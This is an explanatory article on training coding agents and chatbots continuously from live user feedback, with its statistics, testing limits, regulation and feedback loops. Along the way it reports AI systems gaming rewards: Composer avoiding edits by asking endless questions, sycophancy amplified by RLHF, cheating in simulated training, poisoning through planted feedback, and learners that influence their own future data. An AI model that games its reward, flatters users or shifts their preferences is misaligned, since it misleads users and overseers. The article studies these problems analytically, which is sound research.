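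They do not explain the quirk, but scoring each turn separately would have this effect. Suppose an edit again has a 30% chance of success, for an average reward of −0.4, while a question earns 0. If the user's answer raises the chance of success to 80%, the next edit earns 0.6 on average and the question was worthwhile. If the answer doesn't help, an edit still earns −0.4 on average and another question earns 0, so the model does best by asking again, however many questions it has already asked.

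Cursor noticed the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the new reward. A reward could judge the whole session and count a series of questions that produced no usable code as a failure, but many sessions should end without any new code. In the SWE-chat data, 18% of prompts asked the agent to explain existing code or behaviour, and in 25% of sessions the developer wrote all the code that was committed (saved to the project's history). A penalty for not editing would punish good work in such sessions.

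A stable editing rate doesn't show that the agent asks questions at the right times either. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3% of turns. Given how often its users had to correct it, some extra questions would probably have helped.

Similar problems arise without live users. While training Composer 2 in simulation, Cursor found the model starting to write long reasoning in code comments, or to use no tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and sometimes adds rewards to correct them. It also penalises the model for creating to-do lists and leaving items unfinished. Live training can go wrong in more places, because the reward also depends on the software that records and filters users' reactions.

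### What corrections and surviving code measure

Developers correct agents often enough to provide plenty of feedback. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted the agent on 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards on another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These users were early adopters working on public projects, and a language model identified the pushback, so the rate among Cursor's users could be quite different.

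A correction doesn't necessarily mean the agent has failed. A language model also rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user an "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout but corrects the agent's work in detail. For such a user, a follow-up that sounds dissatisfied may be a normal part of the work. If Cursor's reward counts it as a failure, training could favour small, uncontroversial changes over ambitious ones that need a few corrections.

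Code survival has a different weakness as a training signal, because developers may keep code they haven't checked carefully. About 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in a commit, and developers deleted about 30%. The share that survived was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% where the agent and developer both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that vibe coders may have received better code or checked it less carefully.

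Their security results make the second explanation, careless checking, hard to dismiss. A program that scans code for known weaknesses found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in vibe coding, compared with 0.15 in the shared sessions and 0.12 where humans wrote everything. The projects and tasks also differed, so this doesn't prove that careless checking caused the difference. But a reward for code that survives would have scored the vibe coding sessions highest, even though they were the least secure.

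### Using the words of a correction

A developer's correction often identifies the step that went wrong, but a single reward for the whole session discards that information. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses it. A company or individual runs the model on a server, and the user's agent software sends it requests. Each new request includes the response to the agent's last action, such as a user's reply, an error message or a test result.

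A separate judge model scores each action several times, based on the action and the reaction to it, as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The majority score becomes the reward. Because each turn gets its own score, a bad action no longer counts against the whole session. If the reaction includes a useful correction, the judge also turns it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and checks how the probabilities from the agent's model change.

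Suppose an agent edits a file without reading it, and the user replies that it should have checked the file first. The model might have given reading the file at that point a 10% probability without the hint and 60% with it. The logarithm of the ratio is log(0.6/0.1) ≈ 1.79, so training pushes strongly towards reading the file. Where the hint makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so training doesn't push either way. The correction therefore mainly changes the step it concerns.

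Few replies contain a usable hint, whereas the judge can score every turn, so the system combines the two:

loss = w₁ · (loss from the scores) + w₂ · (loss from the hints)

A bad hint can make training unstable. The system therefore limits the size of the log-ratios and, when there are several possible hints, chooses the one whose predicted tokens overlap most with those to which the model already assigned high probability.

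Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated users with different professions and preferences. The model adapted to them within about 10.3 sessions, faster than methods that stored memories or written skills. This is encouraging, but the test relied on simulated users, whose errors Cursor wanted to avoid. Real people may give vague or contradictory corrections, or change their minds.

When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it called credit assignment "an increasingly difficult challenge" because a session can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. To address this, Cursor has also begun using written feedback, in a method it calls "targeted RL with textual feedback". The name refers to a way of assigning credit and does not imply that the feedback came from live users.

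### Longer tasks and specialised models

Most interactions with Composer are short enough that Cursor gets feedback within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

Whether this would help training depends on how much clearer the feedback became. With a tenth as many verdicts, each would have to track the quality of the work roughly three times as closely (the square root of ten) to give an equally precise estimate. Training would also have to spread the credit from each verdict over more steps.

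Delayed feedback also makes it harder to keep the data on-policy. Suppose Cursor replaces the checkpoint every five hours and tasks start at a steady rate. If feedback takes an hour, at most 80% of tasks get it before the next release. If it takes four hours, at most 20% do. Cursor could wait longer between releases or learn from feedback on older checkpoints. In simulated training, it partly avoids the problem by updating the model's weights during a session, so that later steps come from a more recent version. Jackson and colleagues say they are adapting the live loop to longer tasks but do not describe how.

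They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Composer is already specialised. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, one of its developers reasons that a model's weights have finite capacity, so devoting them to software engineering in Cursor makes the model better and cheaper to run. Live training could specialise it further, because a company's own sessions show how its programmers work.

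A single company produces much less data. If its 1,000 programmers each run ten agent sessions a day, it needs four days to produce the 40,000 sessions that, by the earlier estimate, are required to detect an action that raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Following a strong local convention might raise that chance by ten points, which takes only 400 sessions to detect, or less than an hour's work for the whole company. Specialisation therefore looks more promising for teaching a model a company's habits than for making it a better programmer. It could also teach bad habits, since a team that rarely checks its agent's code would reward whatever the agent wrote.

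### Live training in late 2026

The March post remains the most detailed account of a company training an agent on live sessions. Cursor released Composer 2 the same month and Composer 2.5 in May. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that both build on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor was still using Composer 2.5 in July, when it had groups of agents rebuild a database program. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that the agents' weights were frozen, so they kept a written guide to pass on what they discovered during the job.

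SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August for $60 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX had already merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models. On 30 November, SpaceX renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build. Users can still choose models from other companies, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Neither that article nor Cursor's own announcement of the sale (2026) mentions real-time reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether Composer's five-hour cycle is still running.

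Grok 4.5, a larger model released in July, was the first that the two companies built together. Its training included coding data from Cursor, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. A company can train on a large stored collection of sessions months after they took place, so using this data does not by itself make the training a live loop.

Elon Musk made a stronger claim about Grok itself in February 2026, when he announced that Grok 4.2 would improve every week from use and feedback, according to Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog. In the announcement, he did not say which user reactions xAI would use, how it would turn them into rewards, or whether each weekly update would change the weights. A company can also improve a chatbot without changing its weights, by changing its system prompt or tools.

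Musk's description of a later model's training sounds conventional. In November, The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* quoted him as saying that pre-training was complete, reinforcement learning was under way, test scores were starting to rise and a limited release to users would follow. The training could have used feedback from earlier versions, but his description does not show the model learning from its users week by week.

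Open-source developers have made it easier for other companies to build live training loops, but have published little evidence from real use. In October 2025, RLinf announced that it was putting its version of Cursor's completion loop into production for testing, and recommended starting with users who opt in. That loop covers single completions rather than agents. Wang and colleagues have released software that can train an agent while people use it, but their evidence that the agent adapts to users comes from simulations.

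## Testing a model that changes every few hours

A fast loop leaves little time for testing. Composer's cycle lasts about five hours, and data collection and training take up part of that time. Some faults appear within minutes, but others are too rare, too small or too slow to show before the next checkpoint.

### What each check can find

An offline test suite, such as CursorBench, is quick because a company can run its tasks in parallel. It will detect that a model can no longer call a tool or has become much worse at one programming language. It tests only the behaviour that someone wrote a task for, which is why OpenAI's offline tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025.

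Rare faults also slip past. If a fault affects a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 reply in 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical tasks has about a 10% chance of triggering it. A company can raise that chance by writing prompts that tend to provoke the fault, but the results then don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use.

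In a staged rollout, a small share of users gets the candidate model first, and the company widens the release if nothing breaks. This catches crashes, delays and faults that appear only with real requests, and it limits how many people they affect. Cursor's Tab model handles about 25 million requests in an hour and a half. If 1% of them went to a candidate, a fault that affects 1 request in 100,000 would have a 92% chance of occurring at least once, and a one-in-a-million fault a 22% chance, though someone would still have to recognise it.

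Staging also slows the collection of reactions to the latest checkpoint, which the fast loop is meant to train on. If only 1% of users have that checkpoint, an on-policy batch of the usual size would take a hundred times as long to collect.

Companies continue monitoring after everyone has the new checkpoint. Monitoring draws on far more data than a test and can reveal a trend across many releases, as it did when Composer began to edit less. But without a control group, a company can't easily tell whether the model or its users have changed.

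Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes cheating easier to notice. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This is plausible for broken tool calls, but much less so for flattery or for insecure code that runs, because users may be happy with the result.

### How much data an A/B test needs

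An A/B test has a control group, but it needs a great deal of data when the outcome is rare. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of replies needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 coming from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the data required.

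| Change to detect | Needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| Hearts rise from 0.1% to 0.1097% of messages | 1.7 million prompts |
| Harmful replies rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 | 4.3 million replies |
| The same rise, measured by an imperfect classifier | 44 million replies |
| Users with a lasting problem rise from 2.0% to 2.2% | 81,000 users |

The first row shows the rise in hearts that Meta found with its moderate version. A test with Meta's minimum of a million prompts in each arm would detect a rise of that size only about 56% of the time.

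The second row assumes that every harmful reply is identified. In practice a classifier has to identify them, and the third row assumes one that catches every harmful reply but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. The flagged rate then rises from about 11 to 11.2 per 10,000, and the false alarms add so much noise that the test needs ten times the data. All these figures assume independent observations, but messages from the same user are not independent, so a real test would need more data.

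Whether this test fits into a fast loop depends on traffic. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so an even split would supply the 8.6 million replies for the second row in about half an hour. A product with 2.7 million requests a day, like Tencent's CodeBuddy, would need more than three days. An even split also exposes half the users to an untested candidate. If only 1% of Tab's requests went to the candidate, the same test would take about 14 hours, and Cursor could produce seven or more new checkpoints in that time.

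Testing many outcomes at once makes false alarms more likely. A candidate exactly as good as its predecessor has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance that it looks worse on at least one is 40%. The company can correct for this by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 20, but each measure then needs about 1.9 times as much data to keep the same power. Without the extra data, more harmful candidates will pass.

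### Harms that take weeks

Some harms don't show up in any single reply. A person may come to depend on a chatbot over a month, or learn months later that a decision made on its advice was a bad one. If the company released a new checkpoint every five hours, a person followed for four weeks would use about 134 of them, so no test of one checkpoint could detect these harms.

A company could instead test the loop as a whole by randomly assigning some users to a frozen checkpoint for several weeks, giving the others each new release, and comparing the two groups at the end. With about 81,000 users in each group, it could detect an increase from 2.0% to 2.2% in the share of users affected by a problem. The frozen group would miss any improvements in the meantime and would contribute no fresh data to training. If the test found that the loop did harm, it wouldn't show which of the many updates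 were responsible.

Medicine has the same difficulty with slow outcomes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) describes a study of a blood test for detecting cancer early, which allows up to 30 months for a doctor's diagnosis to confirm the result. The paper adds that the true outcome may be impossible to measure, because a test result changes what patients and doctors do next. A chatbot's advice similarly affects the decisions it is about.

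### Losing a little with every release

A release test that compares each candidate only with its predecessor can let quality decline indefinitely. A company that produces a checkpoint every five hours can release up to about 1,750 a year. If its model starts out completing 60% of its tasks and each release lowers that rate by a thousandth of its value, the model would complete about 10% after 1,750 releases.

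| Releases | Time | Success rate | Fall since the previous release | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 59.94% | 0.06 points | 0.06 points |
| 10 | 2 days | 59.4% | 0.06 points | 0.6 points |
| 47 | 10 days | 57.2% | 0.06 points | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 54.3% | 0.05 points | 5.7 points |

After 100 releases the model has lost nearly 10% of its original success rate. If the company tests each version on a separate sample of 5,000 tasks, it can reliably detect a fall of about 2.7 points. Each release then looks worse than its predecessor hardly more often than it would by chance, but the decline from the starting checkpoint becomes detectable after about ten days. Running both versions on the same tasks would make the comparison more sensitive, but detecting a fall of 0.06 points would still require a very large suite.

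A quality that the reward leaves out can decline this steadily because each update moves the model towards whatever earns more reward. Composer's editing rate kept falling until Cursor changed the reward. If the changes were random, most would cancel out, and a hundred steps of 0.1% up or down would typically leave the model within about 1% of where it began.

Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can occur when drugmakers only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the last. Feng and colleagues studied the problem because the US Food and Drug Administration was considering whether makers of medical software could update their models under a protocol approved in advance. Until then the agency had approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change without a new review.

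The simulations use a model that classifies patients as ill or healthy. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it classifies correctly, and specificity is the corresponding share of healthy patients. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one improves. The simulated manufacturer repeatedly proposes updates that are 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure gets worse. Each update is acceptable compared with the previous model, but after two updates both measures are 1.25 points lower than at the start, and after eight they are 5 points lower.

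Quality declined consistently when the protocol compared each candidate only with the version in use. Quality held up much better under two protocols that required a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

These protocols also put the burden of proof on the new model. Cursor checks that a new checkpoint shows no significant regressions, and if "significant" has its statistical meaning, this check is easier to pass when the test is small. Feng and colleagues use a non-inferiority test, where a small test makes approval harder because it requires enough evidence that the candidate is no worse than the reference by more than a set margin.

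### Comparing with a fixed checkpoint

Comparing every candidate with the same old checkpoint guards against drift only until the model improves. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the proposed models got better for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Comparing them only with the original model was little better than approving everything, because even a bad update could beat the original. Developers therefore have to replace the reference checkpoint when a newer version has proved better, and only then.

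Live comparisons require the company to keep serving the old checkpoint to some of its users. That checkpoint may not have been trained to use a tool more recently added to the editor, and a candidate could beat it for that reason alone.

Repeated testing also raises the chance of approving a bad update by mistake. Feng and colleagues allowed an average of 0.2 bad approvals in a window of 15 rounds, or a risk of about 1.3% per round if shared equally. A company that wanted the same limit for a year of releases every five hours could allow a risk of only about 0.011% per release, and each test would need roughly 3.3 times as much data as one at the usual 5% level. Applying the limit to a shorter window reduces the data needed for each test but permits more mistakes over the year.

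The guarantees also depend on stable conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods control the error rate only if the data have the same distribution throughout. A live product rarely meets that condition, because programmers take up new libraries and students go on holiday. Feng and colleagues also tested each model only on data gathered after it was proposed, whereas a fixed offline suite is reused for hundreds of releases. A company that keeps selecting checkpoints on the same tasks will tend to favour those that happen to do well on these tasks.

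The company could reduce testing by running quick checks on every release and a thorough comparison once a week. A release every five hours adds up to about 34 a week, and if each had the decline shown in the table, together they would lower the success rate by about 2 points. Detecting a drop of that size takes roughly 9,500 tasks for each version, which is feasible for an offline suite.

### Going back

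When tests miss a problem, a company can roll the model back to an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI needs to be able to do this because it accepts that its evaluations "will lag behind what we learn in practice". Restoring GPT-4o's earlier checkpoint took about 24 hours. At Composer's pace, almost five more checkpoints would have come out in that time, each trained from the one before, unless the company had stopped the loop.

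The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the harder it is to decide which earlier version to restore. Suppose a company discovers a rise in harmful replies after ten days and 48 releases. If a single update caused it, the company can test a checkpoint from the middle of the period, rule out the half that cannot contain the cause, and repeat. Six comparisons will find the update, though each may need millions of replies. If the fault built up gradually, no single update is to blame, and the company must choose how much recent improvement to give up.

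Restoring the earlier weights doesn't undo all the effects of the faulty checkpoints. The logs still contain users' reactions to those checkpoints, and training the restored model on them would mean using off-policy data. Any code from those checkpoints that programmers have already merged also stays in their projects until somebody removes it.

### When a new version needs a new evaluation

Most companies and legislators write their rules for models that come out in separate releases. In May 2025, OpenAI said it publishes system cards, its reports on safety testing, for "big new launches". It tested for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, when a model might be at the frontier. It also used red teams, people who try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. Smaller updates got the ordinary checks.

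After the sycophancy rollback, OpenAI wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", but for incremental updates it promised only to explain known limitations, which is less than a full system card. When a new checkpoint is released every few hours, every release may be small. It would be better to base the timing of full evaluations on the total change since the last one, perhaps running one after a set number of releases or when the current model's probabilities differ by a set amount from those of the last fully evaluated model.

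California's law on large AI models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), raises the same problem. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it took effect on 1 January 2026 and imposes duties on developers before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. These duties include publishing a transparency report, which the law firm ZwillGen says all frontier developers must do. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year.

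The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later reinforcement learning. It covers a chatbot or coding agent if the model behind it is large enough, whatever people use it for. A small code-completion model is unlikely to qualify. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require a new report. A developer that compared each checkpoint only with the previous one might never find enough change to require a report.

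### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after going on the market. Providers must minimise the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must mitigate any feedback loops that arise. For example, a hiring tool might learn from which applicants recruiters invite to interview. Recruiters mostly invite people near the top of the tool's list, so training on those invitations would reinforce its existing ranking, even if that ranking was biased.

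It is unclear whether the wording covers products like Composer, whose weights stay fixed between releases, because the product could be said to continue learning even though no single checkpoint does. Article 15 also requires providers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions and, where appropriate, to protect the system against people who manipulate its training data. Frequent retraining makes both harder, since the stated accuracy has to remain correct as the model changes and any user's reaction may become training data.

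None of this binds anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, as the table shows.

| Provision | Applies from | Chatbots and coding assistants |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, transparency report | 1 January 2026 | Covered if the underlying model is a frontier model |
| AI Act, Article 50, transparency | 2 August 2026 | Chatbots covered, but the duties concern disclosure |
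| AI Act, Article 15, systems listed by use in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Covered only for high-risk uses |
| AI Act, Article 15, systems under the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Covered only in regulated products |

In December 2026, Article 50 is the part of the Act that most visibly affects an ordinary chatbot. The law firm Cobalt notes that the postponement didn't change Article 50's starting date, although providers of older systems that generate content had until 2 December to comply with the duty to mark that content. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including a duty to evaluate the most capable ones. High-risk systems already on the market when Article 15 takes effect will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a model that changes constantly may not stay exempt for long.

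General chatbots and coding assistants are not on the list of high-risk uses. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A company that turns a chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants therefore becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

The high-risk rules may also apply to the original provider. The European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. According to datalawgy's reading in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider who markets a system as broadly applicable must consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

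If a system does count as high-risk, a "substantial modification" makes it a new system under the Act, and it needs another conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from companies including Microsoft and Apple, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

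As an exception for systems that keep learning, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications. CERRE thinks this could include learning from users' feedback, provided the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. A provider might declare, for example, that it will retrain the hiring tool every night and that accuracy will stay within one point of the assessed level for every group of applicants.

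Limits on how far a system can change before it needs a new assessment suit frequent updates better than a separate review of every release. They also guard against one kind of drift, because they refer to the system as first assessed and don't move with each update. But a system that had improved a great deal could lose all its gains without breaching the limits, a weakness that Feng and colleagues found in comparisons with an original model. The provider also has an incentive to set wide limits because they lead to fewer new assessments.

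The test doesn't carry over to a general-purpose chatbot, which, as CERRE points out, has no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline. Even the legal status of the chatbot's A/B tests is uncertain. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, and CERRE finds no equivalent for other systems. Under a strict reading, a company could face the Act's full obligations each time it tried a candidate model on users, while a loose reading could let it keep a model in public use by calling it a test.

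## What happens when each model learns from users of the last one

Each release changes the data for the next one, because users react to what the current model does. Over many rounds, this can go wrong in three ways. The first is over-optimisation, where training pushes a reward so high that it stops tracking the user satisfaction it is meant to measure. The second is selection, where the model learns the preferences of the people who stay, react and share their data, even if they differ from other users. The third is influence, where the model changes what users want and the next model learns from their new tastes.

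### Pushing an imperfect reward

The effect of a small error in a reward can grow over many rounds. Suppose a reward model scores flattering replies 0.02 higher than candid ones. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by e^(0.02/0.1), or about 1.22. If 5% of replies were flattering before training, about 6% are afterwards. The effect of further rounds depends on which model the penalty uses as its reference.

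| Rounds of training | Reference is always the original model | Reference is the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% flattering | 6% flattering |
| 10 | 6% | 28% |
| 20 | 6% | 74% |
| 34 (a week, at one every five hours) | 6% | 98% |

Each round multiplies the odds by another factor of 1.22 if the reference moves, whereas a fixed reference makes the reward and the penalty balance at the same point every time.

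*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports similar results from simulations in which a "gold-standard" reward model replaced human judgement and the policy trained on imperfect approximations of it. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round as the approximations improved, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Starting each round from the base model was the most robust approach, though it left less room for optimisation.

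This supports collecting fresh feedback often. Jackson and colleagues make a related argument for Cursor's short cycle, which is that training on data from older checkpoints would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

But the gold standard in the simulation was correct by definition. In a product, the fresh labels come from users, so a more accurate reward model only gets better at predicting their approval, including any approval of flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that preference training makes a model more sycophantic when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the starting model's high-reward replies. A company could check for this before training. If 10% of a model's replies are sycophantic but 25% of its highest-scoring ones are, training on that reward will probably make the model more sycophantic.

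### Who is left to give feedback

A model's scores can rise without the model improving if the people it serves badly leave. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies this process with the mathematics of natural selection. It assumes that groups of users who get more accurate predictions grow relative to the others, because satisfied people invite friends and dissatisfied people quit.

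In a hypothetical product with two equal-sized groups of users, a fixed model is right 80% of the time for one group and 60% for the other, so its measured accuracy is 70%. If the groups grow in proportion to their accuracy, then after five rounds the better-served group makes up 81% of users and accuracy is 76%. After ten rounds the figures are 95% and 79%, although the model has not changed. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that with a fixed model this process always ends with only the best-served group remaining, and with overall accuracy at least as high as at the start.

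Retraining may not keep the smaller group from leaving, because the larger group supplies more of the data. With unlimited data and computing power, the two groups can coexist, but the balance is unstable and a small disturbance shifts it towards one of them. Under more realistic conditions, such as limited data and noisy labels, a stable mixture becomes possible. In theory, then, a product can keep its minorities, but a rising accept rate is weak evidence of progress unless the company also knows who left. Saig and Rosenfeld add that a model may be equally accurate for every current group because of who left earlier.

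A randomised A/B test protects against part of the problem, since both versions start with similar users. But it includes only current users, so people who disliked the product enough to leave have no influence on the result.

Some people give up only some uses of a product. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed flattery, stopped conversing with the chatbot and kept using it for practical tasks. Their dislike of flattery then no longer shows up in the conversations where the model flatters.

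The training data also depends on which users allow their data to be used. Programmers who turn on Cursor's Privacy Mode, for example, contribute nothing to training. Suppose 60% of a coding tool's users are professionals and the rest are hobbyists, and 80% of the professionals withhold their data, compared with 20% of the hobbyists. If everyone uses the tool equally, professionals supply only 27% of the training data, and the model adapts mainly to hobbyists. The company could give the remaining professionals' data more weight, but that helps only if they resemble the ones who opted out.

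The mix of people who give feedback can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. Newer models may have made fewer basic mistakes, so people submitted fewer complaints about such mistakes and emotionally charged conversations made up more of the sample. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or the models may have changed. The data can't separate these possible causes, and a company that trained on such ratings would have the same difficulty.

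Malicious raters can also plant content in a shared model through their feedback, as *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) demonstrates.

### When the model changes what users want

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean any change in the data that the algorithm causes. The algorithm may change who the users are. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory stories attracts people with extreme views and drives moderate readers away. The algorithm may also change what existing users want. People who have seen a false story find it more believable, and so probably take more interest in similar stories.

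Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. They write D(θ) for the data that appear when a model with weights θ is in use. Each round of retraining then chooses

θ(next) = the weights with the lowest average loss on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives back the same model.

A model with a single number shows how this works. Let x be the average number of compliments in a chatbot's reply. Suppose users would reward 0.2 compliments per reply if the chatbot had no effect on their tastes, and that each compliment they are used to adds b to the number they reward. If every new model gives users exactly what they reward, then

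x(next) = 0.2 + b·x

The model stops changing when x(next) equals x, at x = 0.2/(1 − b). If b is 0.5, this is 0.4, twice what users originally wanted. A model that starts with no compliments moves to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.35, halving the remaining gap to 0.4 each round. After seven rounds, the gap is below 1% of its original size.

| Influence b | Settles at | Rounds until the gap is below 1% | With a release every five hours | With a release every quarter |
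|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 compliments | 7 | 35 hours | 21 months |
| 0.9 | 2 compliments | 44 | 9 days | 11 years |
| 1.1 | Never | – | – | – |

When b is above 1, each round adds more compliments than the one before. By the formula, the chatbot would give about 49 compliments per reply after a week of releases every five hours. Users would object or the company would intervene long before that, so the straight line can describe only the early stage of a runaway loop.

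Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general result of the same kind. Retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the weights, and if the loss is smooth and curves upwards everywhere at more than some minimum rate. If any one of these conditions is not met, retraining can fail to converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. The loss of a large neural network does not have the required curvature, so the theorem does not apply to chatbots.

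### Users who change more slowly than the model

The times in the table assume that users adjust completely between releases, but few people change their tastes in five hours. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory to users whose behaviour depends on earlier models as well as the current one. In one version, a fixed fraction of the population's behaviour adjusts each round and the rest carries over.

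Suppose that fraction is a tenth and b is 0.5. The number of compliments still settles at 0.4, but each round closes only 5% of the remaining gap to that level, so closing 99% of it takes 90 rounds. At one release every five hours, that is about 19 days instead of 35 hours. If tastes take months to change, the loop will take months to settle however often the company retrains. A week-long A/B test would then measure only the start of the effect.

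Memory can also make a loop less stable. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the latest outcome depends equally on the current model and the previous outcome, each multiplied by ε. The simpler theory requires ε to be below 1, but with memory the two effects add up, and retraining settles only if ε is below one half. One remedy is to wait until users have finished adjusting to a model before retraining. This can reduce the number of retraining rounds, but it gives up the fast cadence that Cursor values. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to data that can depend on the entire history of released models.

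### Holding the loop in place

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about strong influence. He separates what people want into a part that doesn't depend on the model, the stable signal, and a part that the model causes. In the compliment example, these are 0.2 and b·x. He then adds a penalty of strength δ on the size of the prediction, which changes the formula to

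x(next) = (0.2 + b·x) / (1 + δ)

This settles whenever b is positive and less than 1 + δ. With b = 1.1 and δ = 0.5, the runaway chatbot levels off at 0.5 compliments per reply.

The penalty has to pull towards something fixed. If it applies to the distance from the previous release instead, the same calculation gives

x(next) = (0.2 + (b + δ)·x) / (1 + δ)

With the same numbers, each change is still about 1.07 times the last, so the penalty slows the runaway but doesn't stop it. A fixed reference therefore helps against influence for much the same reason it helps against over-optimisation.

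Hardt also shows how to measure the strength of influence, b, from three successive models. If the chatbot goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.35 compliments, the second change is half the first, so b is 0.5. The method requires the stable signal and b to stay constant, a strong assumption for a product that adds features and users every week.

Influence can also differ between qualities, so retraining most amplifies the ones users most easily learn to like. If users independently want 0.2 units of each of two qualities, and b is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second, the first stays at 0.2 and the second settles at 1.

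A loop that settles may not settle on a good model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, even by the designer's measure of loss. In the compliment example, users might be best served by 0.2 compliments per reply, but the company would find that its model, at 0.4, matched current demand exactly, and it would find the same in each new round of data.

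### When influence pays

In the cases described so far, the model changes users by accident, because retraining treats each round's data as fixed. A different training procedure can reward the model for changing them. Krueger and colleagues tested this with simple problems in which a learner could accept a worse result now to make its next task easier. Under ordinary training, learners generally did not make this trade. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Learners often began to make the trade, because those that happened to do so had better results by the time the procedure compared them.

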